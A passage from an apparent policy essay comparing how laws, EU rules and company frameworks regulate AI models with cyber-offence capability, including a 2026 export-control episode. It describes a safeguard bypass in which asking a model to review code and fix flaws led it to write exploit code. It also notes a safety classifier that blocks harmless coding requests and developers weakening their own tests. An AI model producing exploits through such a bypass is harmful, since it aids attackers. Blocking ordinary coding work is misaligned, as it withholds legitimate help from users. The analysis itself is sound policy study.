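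It is hard to know before training what a model will be able to do, so most of these laws use the amount of computation as a first filter. A common estimate for pretraining is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. On pretraining alone, that is well above the European threshold and just below the Californian one.

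| Rule | Computation threshold, in operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, for reporting to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, for a presumption of systemic risk | Duties on these models have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed, and due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

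The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to qualify if the computation used to train it exceeds a set threshold, though its developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act lets the Commission enforce these duties from August 2026.

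Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons and similar threats, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It defines the cyber risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, such as by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities and the generation of exploits. Signatories must also describe their training methods and data to the EU's AI Office, and the Code gives filtering that data as an example of a safety measure. Regulators can therefore learn something about how a capability arose, but signatories have the same duty to assess it whether or not they intended to develop it.

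California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition does not require anyone to intend the harm.

The law's definition covers hacking only when a model carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight". It would probably exclude an attack in which a criminal directed every stage and used the model only to write the exploits, however much damage the attack did.

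New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. These state laws mostly require plans, disclosures and reports. They don't require developers to compensate the victims of an attack or to remove a dangerous skill.

### OpenAI's thresholds and Anthropic's policy

Companies' own safety frameworks also start from capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards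 in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI still released the model but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group. The level depends on what a model can do with suitable tools, so Astra would have reached it whether its skill came from practising attacks or from general programming.

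Anthropic has treated cyber risk less formally in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The versions in force in 2024 and 2025 set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, each tied to required safeguards, but listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published roadmaps and risk reports. Its strictest cyber measures, such as withholding Mythos Preview from the public, therefore seem to have come from decisions about particular models more than from a fixed threshold.

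Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's cyber rules make safeguards depend on how a model gained a capability. Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about whether it trained models on cyber tasks, but it did so in announcements and system cards, to explain where the skill came from.

### The June 2026 export controls

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

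The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day as the order, that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company understood the method as essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. If that is right, the order resulted from a request that a software maintainer might make every day.

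Anthropic later acknowledged that the model had identified several vulnerabilities and produced code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When it tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic argued that the bypass had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos-class models. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though a competitor with access to those models could check it.

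Earlier controls on AI had covered chips or a model's weights, but this order covered the model itself and treated using it over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and that a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. The order's legal grounds included the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, yet it applied to people from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

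The government withdrew the controls in stages. On June 26 it exempted a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

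Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, so that a small bypass would let through only those requests and not the dangerous ones.

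OpenAI also initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive testing but wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Moving the choice of customers from developers to a government department without published criteria doesn't make it easier to challenge.

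The government issued the order because it feared that outsiders could access a dangerous capability. Its decision did not depend on Anthropic's purpose in building Fable 5, which was general use, or on whether Anthropic had trained the model on cyber tasks. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

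### What each kind of rule rewards

The rules encourage developers to do different things, and some of the effects are unwelcome.

| What triggers the rule | A developer's best defence | What the rule encourages | What it may discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The product was made and sold for lawful uses | Honest marketing and keeping attack tasks out of training | Advertising or specialising in security |
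| Knowledge of misuse | The developer didn't know | Acting on clear warnings | Monitoring customers |
| Avoidability | No workable safer design existed | Adopting cheap, effective safeguards | Research that shows a skill can be removed |
| Measured capability | The model lacks the skill | Removing the skill or limiting who can use it | Thorough testing, if developers test their own models |
| Training computation | The model is below the threshold | Efficient training | Large training runs, even for harmless models |

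Purpose rules don't penalize developers for finding out what their models can do, but they provide no legal benefit for doing so either. Under Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a developer that tests its model and discovers that the model can write exploits is no more guilty than before, because the developer still doesn't intend anyone to commit a crime. The same is true under the *Cox* ruling. As Justice Sotomayor pointed out, a company can also stop acting on what it finds.

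Rules based on actual knowledge give developers a stronger reason not to look for problems. The appeals court in the *Cox* case had held the provider liable largely because of the notices it received. Under that approach, a developer that monitors its customers collects evidence against itself. US export rules address this by treating someone who deliberately avoids the facts as knowing them. That helps when the warning signs are obvious, but is harder to apply to a company that simply never ran an expensive test.

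A purpose rule can also favour developers that know less about their training tasks. A developer that never searches those tasks for security puzzles can truthfully say it did not deliberately train on them. If it finds some and keeps them to help defenders, it has a weaker claim that its model's purpose is purely general, though the exemptions for authorised testing and vulnerability disclosure give defensive work some protection.

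Avoidability rules have a different weakness, which is that they may discourage research into safer designs. If a company shows that it can remove exploit skill from a large model, a claimant could cite that work as evidence that the company's next product could have been designed more safely. US evidence rules generally stop claimants from using improvements made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective, but they don't exclude research the company did before the injury. Its lawyers might therefore prefer that it not do the research. Courts could reduce this incentive by accepting other people's research as evidence that a safer design was available, since a developer would then gain little by not doing its own.

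Capability rules make the byproduct claim almost irrelevant, but a company that tests its own models can stay below a threshold by testing badly. A weak prompt, a short time limit or a missing tool can make a capable model look harmless. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this by calling for independent evaluators in many cases.

These rules also have to specify what a capability is compared with. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for bypasses. One criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available. The Amazon finding would score low on this criterion, because a much smaller model could produce the same demonstration. The comparison is sensible for a single incident, but applying it to one release after another could excuse a large increase in the skill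 available to attackers, because each new model might add only a little to the last one.
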